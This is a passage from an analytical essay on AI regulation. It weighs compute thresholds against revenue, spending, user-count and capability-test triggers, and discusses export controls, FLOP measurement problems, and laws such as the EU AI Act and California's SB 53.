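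Leading developers have largely stopped publishing the compute figures that would fill this gap. By 2025, according to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods and compute use. Regulators can demand more than the public sees, since the AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission when a model passes the compute threshold. Cloud companies have records that would help officials check developers' figures, but it is unclear whether the Act lets officials demand them.

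Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This is a weak test because efficiency varies so much among honest developers. Mertens and colleagues found that some of a major developer's models use compute about 40 times as efficiently as others. A company that reported a tenth of its true compute could therefore appear to be unusually efficient, and companies that really were would attract suspicion. Protecting whistleblowers, which Erben and colleagues also recommend, seems more promising, because a large training run involves many people who know roughly how big it was.

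FLOP is also becoming a worse common unit. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so an outsider who estimates a developer's compute without knowing which format it used can be off by a factor of two. American export rules adjust for the number format, but training thresholds usually count all operations equally, whatever their format.

Differences in chip design add to the problem. Groq's chips keep their memory on the processor itself, so a rule that limits the speed of separate memory chips doesn't restrict them, however quickly they move data. This matters most for inference, where moving data is often the bottleneck. This also helps explain why the world's capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than its capacity in FLOP. FLOP is still a useful measure for large training runs, where GPUs and Google's TPUs dominate.

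The four properties therefore hold better for chips than for training runs. To enforce export controls, governments need to know where chips are, and they can partly establish this themselves, although smugglers have still moved hundreds of thousands of chips past them. Training thresholds depend on how developers used their chips, which governments mostly learn from the developers.

### Are governments measuring what is convenient?

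Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that the ease of enforcing compute controls, usually counted as an advantage, led American officials to mistakenly treat the danger of an AI system as though it depended mainly on the compute behind it. Agencies were used to writing export controls as numerical limits and enforcing them through shipping licences, and chips suited that system. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials made this mistake because nobody had defined the harm that the controls were meant to prevent.

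Some military systems need so little compute that no plausible chip control would prevent them. Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of parameters, running on small Nvidia processors far less powerful than the chips in AI data centres. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun was built for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

The examples show that compute controls can't stop AI weapons in general. Few defenders claim they can, and Sastry and colleagues write that specialised military models will probably need other approaches. Legal thresholds target general-purpose models, which raise different worries, such as helping novices make biological weapons. So the criticism applies to officials who treat chip controls as a complete policy on military AI, but much less to a threshold for testing large language models.

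Gupta and Reddie's second complaint, a political one, is that because the government never specified what it feared, it could loosen controls without showing that the danger had passed. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that rationed chips by country and restricted exports of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Within four months, a new administration announced it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December it authorised sales of H200s to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. A clearer definition of the danger would have made the reversal harder to justify, though it might not have prevented it.

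One proposal is to define weaponisation by an AI system's capabilities and its users' intentions, and to measure it with constantly updated tests. This works when a developer gives examiners access, but not for the proposal's own military examples, because no foreign army will submit its targeting software for testing. Chip controls are an imprecise way to restrict such an army, but they don't need its cooperation.

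They also argue that compute rules favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply, and hold back poorer countries. Heim and Koessler also reason from the cost of compute but reach the opposite conclusion. They estimate that the compute for a 10²⁶ training run costs about $70 million, so a threshold at that level spares universities and small companies. Both arguments have some merit because they concern different policies. A high training threshold exempts small developers, but a quota on a country's chips affects its universities and start-ups too.

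### Revenue, spending, users or tests

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he asked whether regulators should judge a system's actual risks instead of its cost and compute. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a revenue test. All developers above the compute threshold have some duties, but only those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full safety framework.

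Existing laws and the vetoed bill show how the main alternatives compare.

| Trigger | Example | When a regulator can know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP | Before training | Efficient models below the line |
| Spending | SB 1047, over $100 million of compute as well as 10²⁶ operations | Before training, roughly | Larger runs as chips get cheaper |
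| Revenue | SB 53, over $500 million a year | Before training | Well-funded developers with few sales |
| Users | EU Digital Services Act, 45 million a month for online platforms | After release | Models used internally or by a few people |
| Tested capability | EU AI Act, "high-impact capabilities" | After training | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |

Revenue identifies companies that can afford to comply, but it does not provide information about a particular model. A start-up with billions from investors and no product could train a frontier model and stay below the revenue limit. Revenue is therefore a sensible way to divide duties among developers that another test has already identified, which is how California uses it.

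Transformer argues that the money spent on a model tracks its performance less well than training compute does. This is doubtful for spending on compute alone, which is nearly proportional to training compute at any given time. Over time, though, a dollar buys more compute as chips improve. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. If chips keep doubling their performance per dollar every 2.1 years, the same sum will buy over 5 × 10²⁶ in 2028. A limit on total spending would have the advantage of covering expert data and research staff, which a count of FLOP ignores, but companies could dispute which salaries belong to which model.

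Counting a model's users makes sense for harms that grow with popularity, such as biased answers or widespread failures. But it comes too late for a model that a developer runs only inside its own laboratory, and it misses a model that ten people use to design a pathogen.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but thorough ones are slow and expensive. Transformer warns that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many start-ups, and that most of the models tested would obviously have none. Regulators therefore need a cheaper measure to choose which models to test, and compute is the most practical one available before training.

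The AI Act combines a compute threshold with case-by-case designation. A model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Designation meets Hooker's objection about dangerous small models in principle, but developers have no duty to report models below the threshold, so officials must first learn from another source that a smaller model is worth examining.
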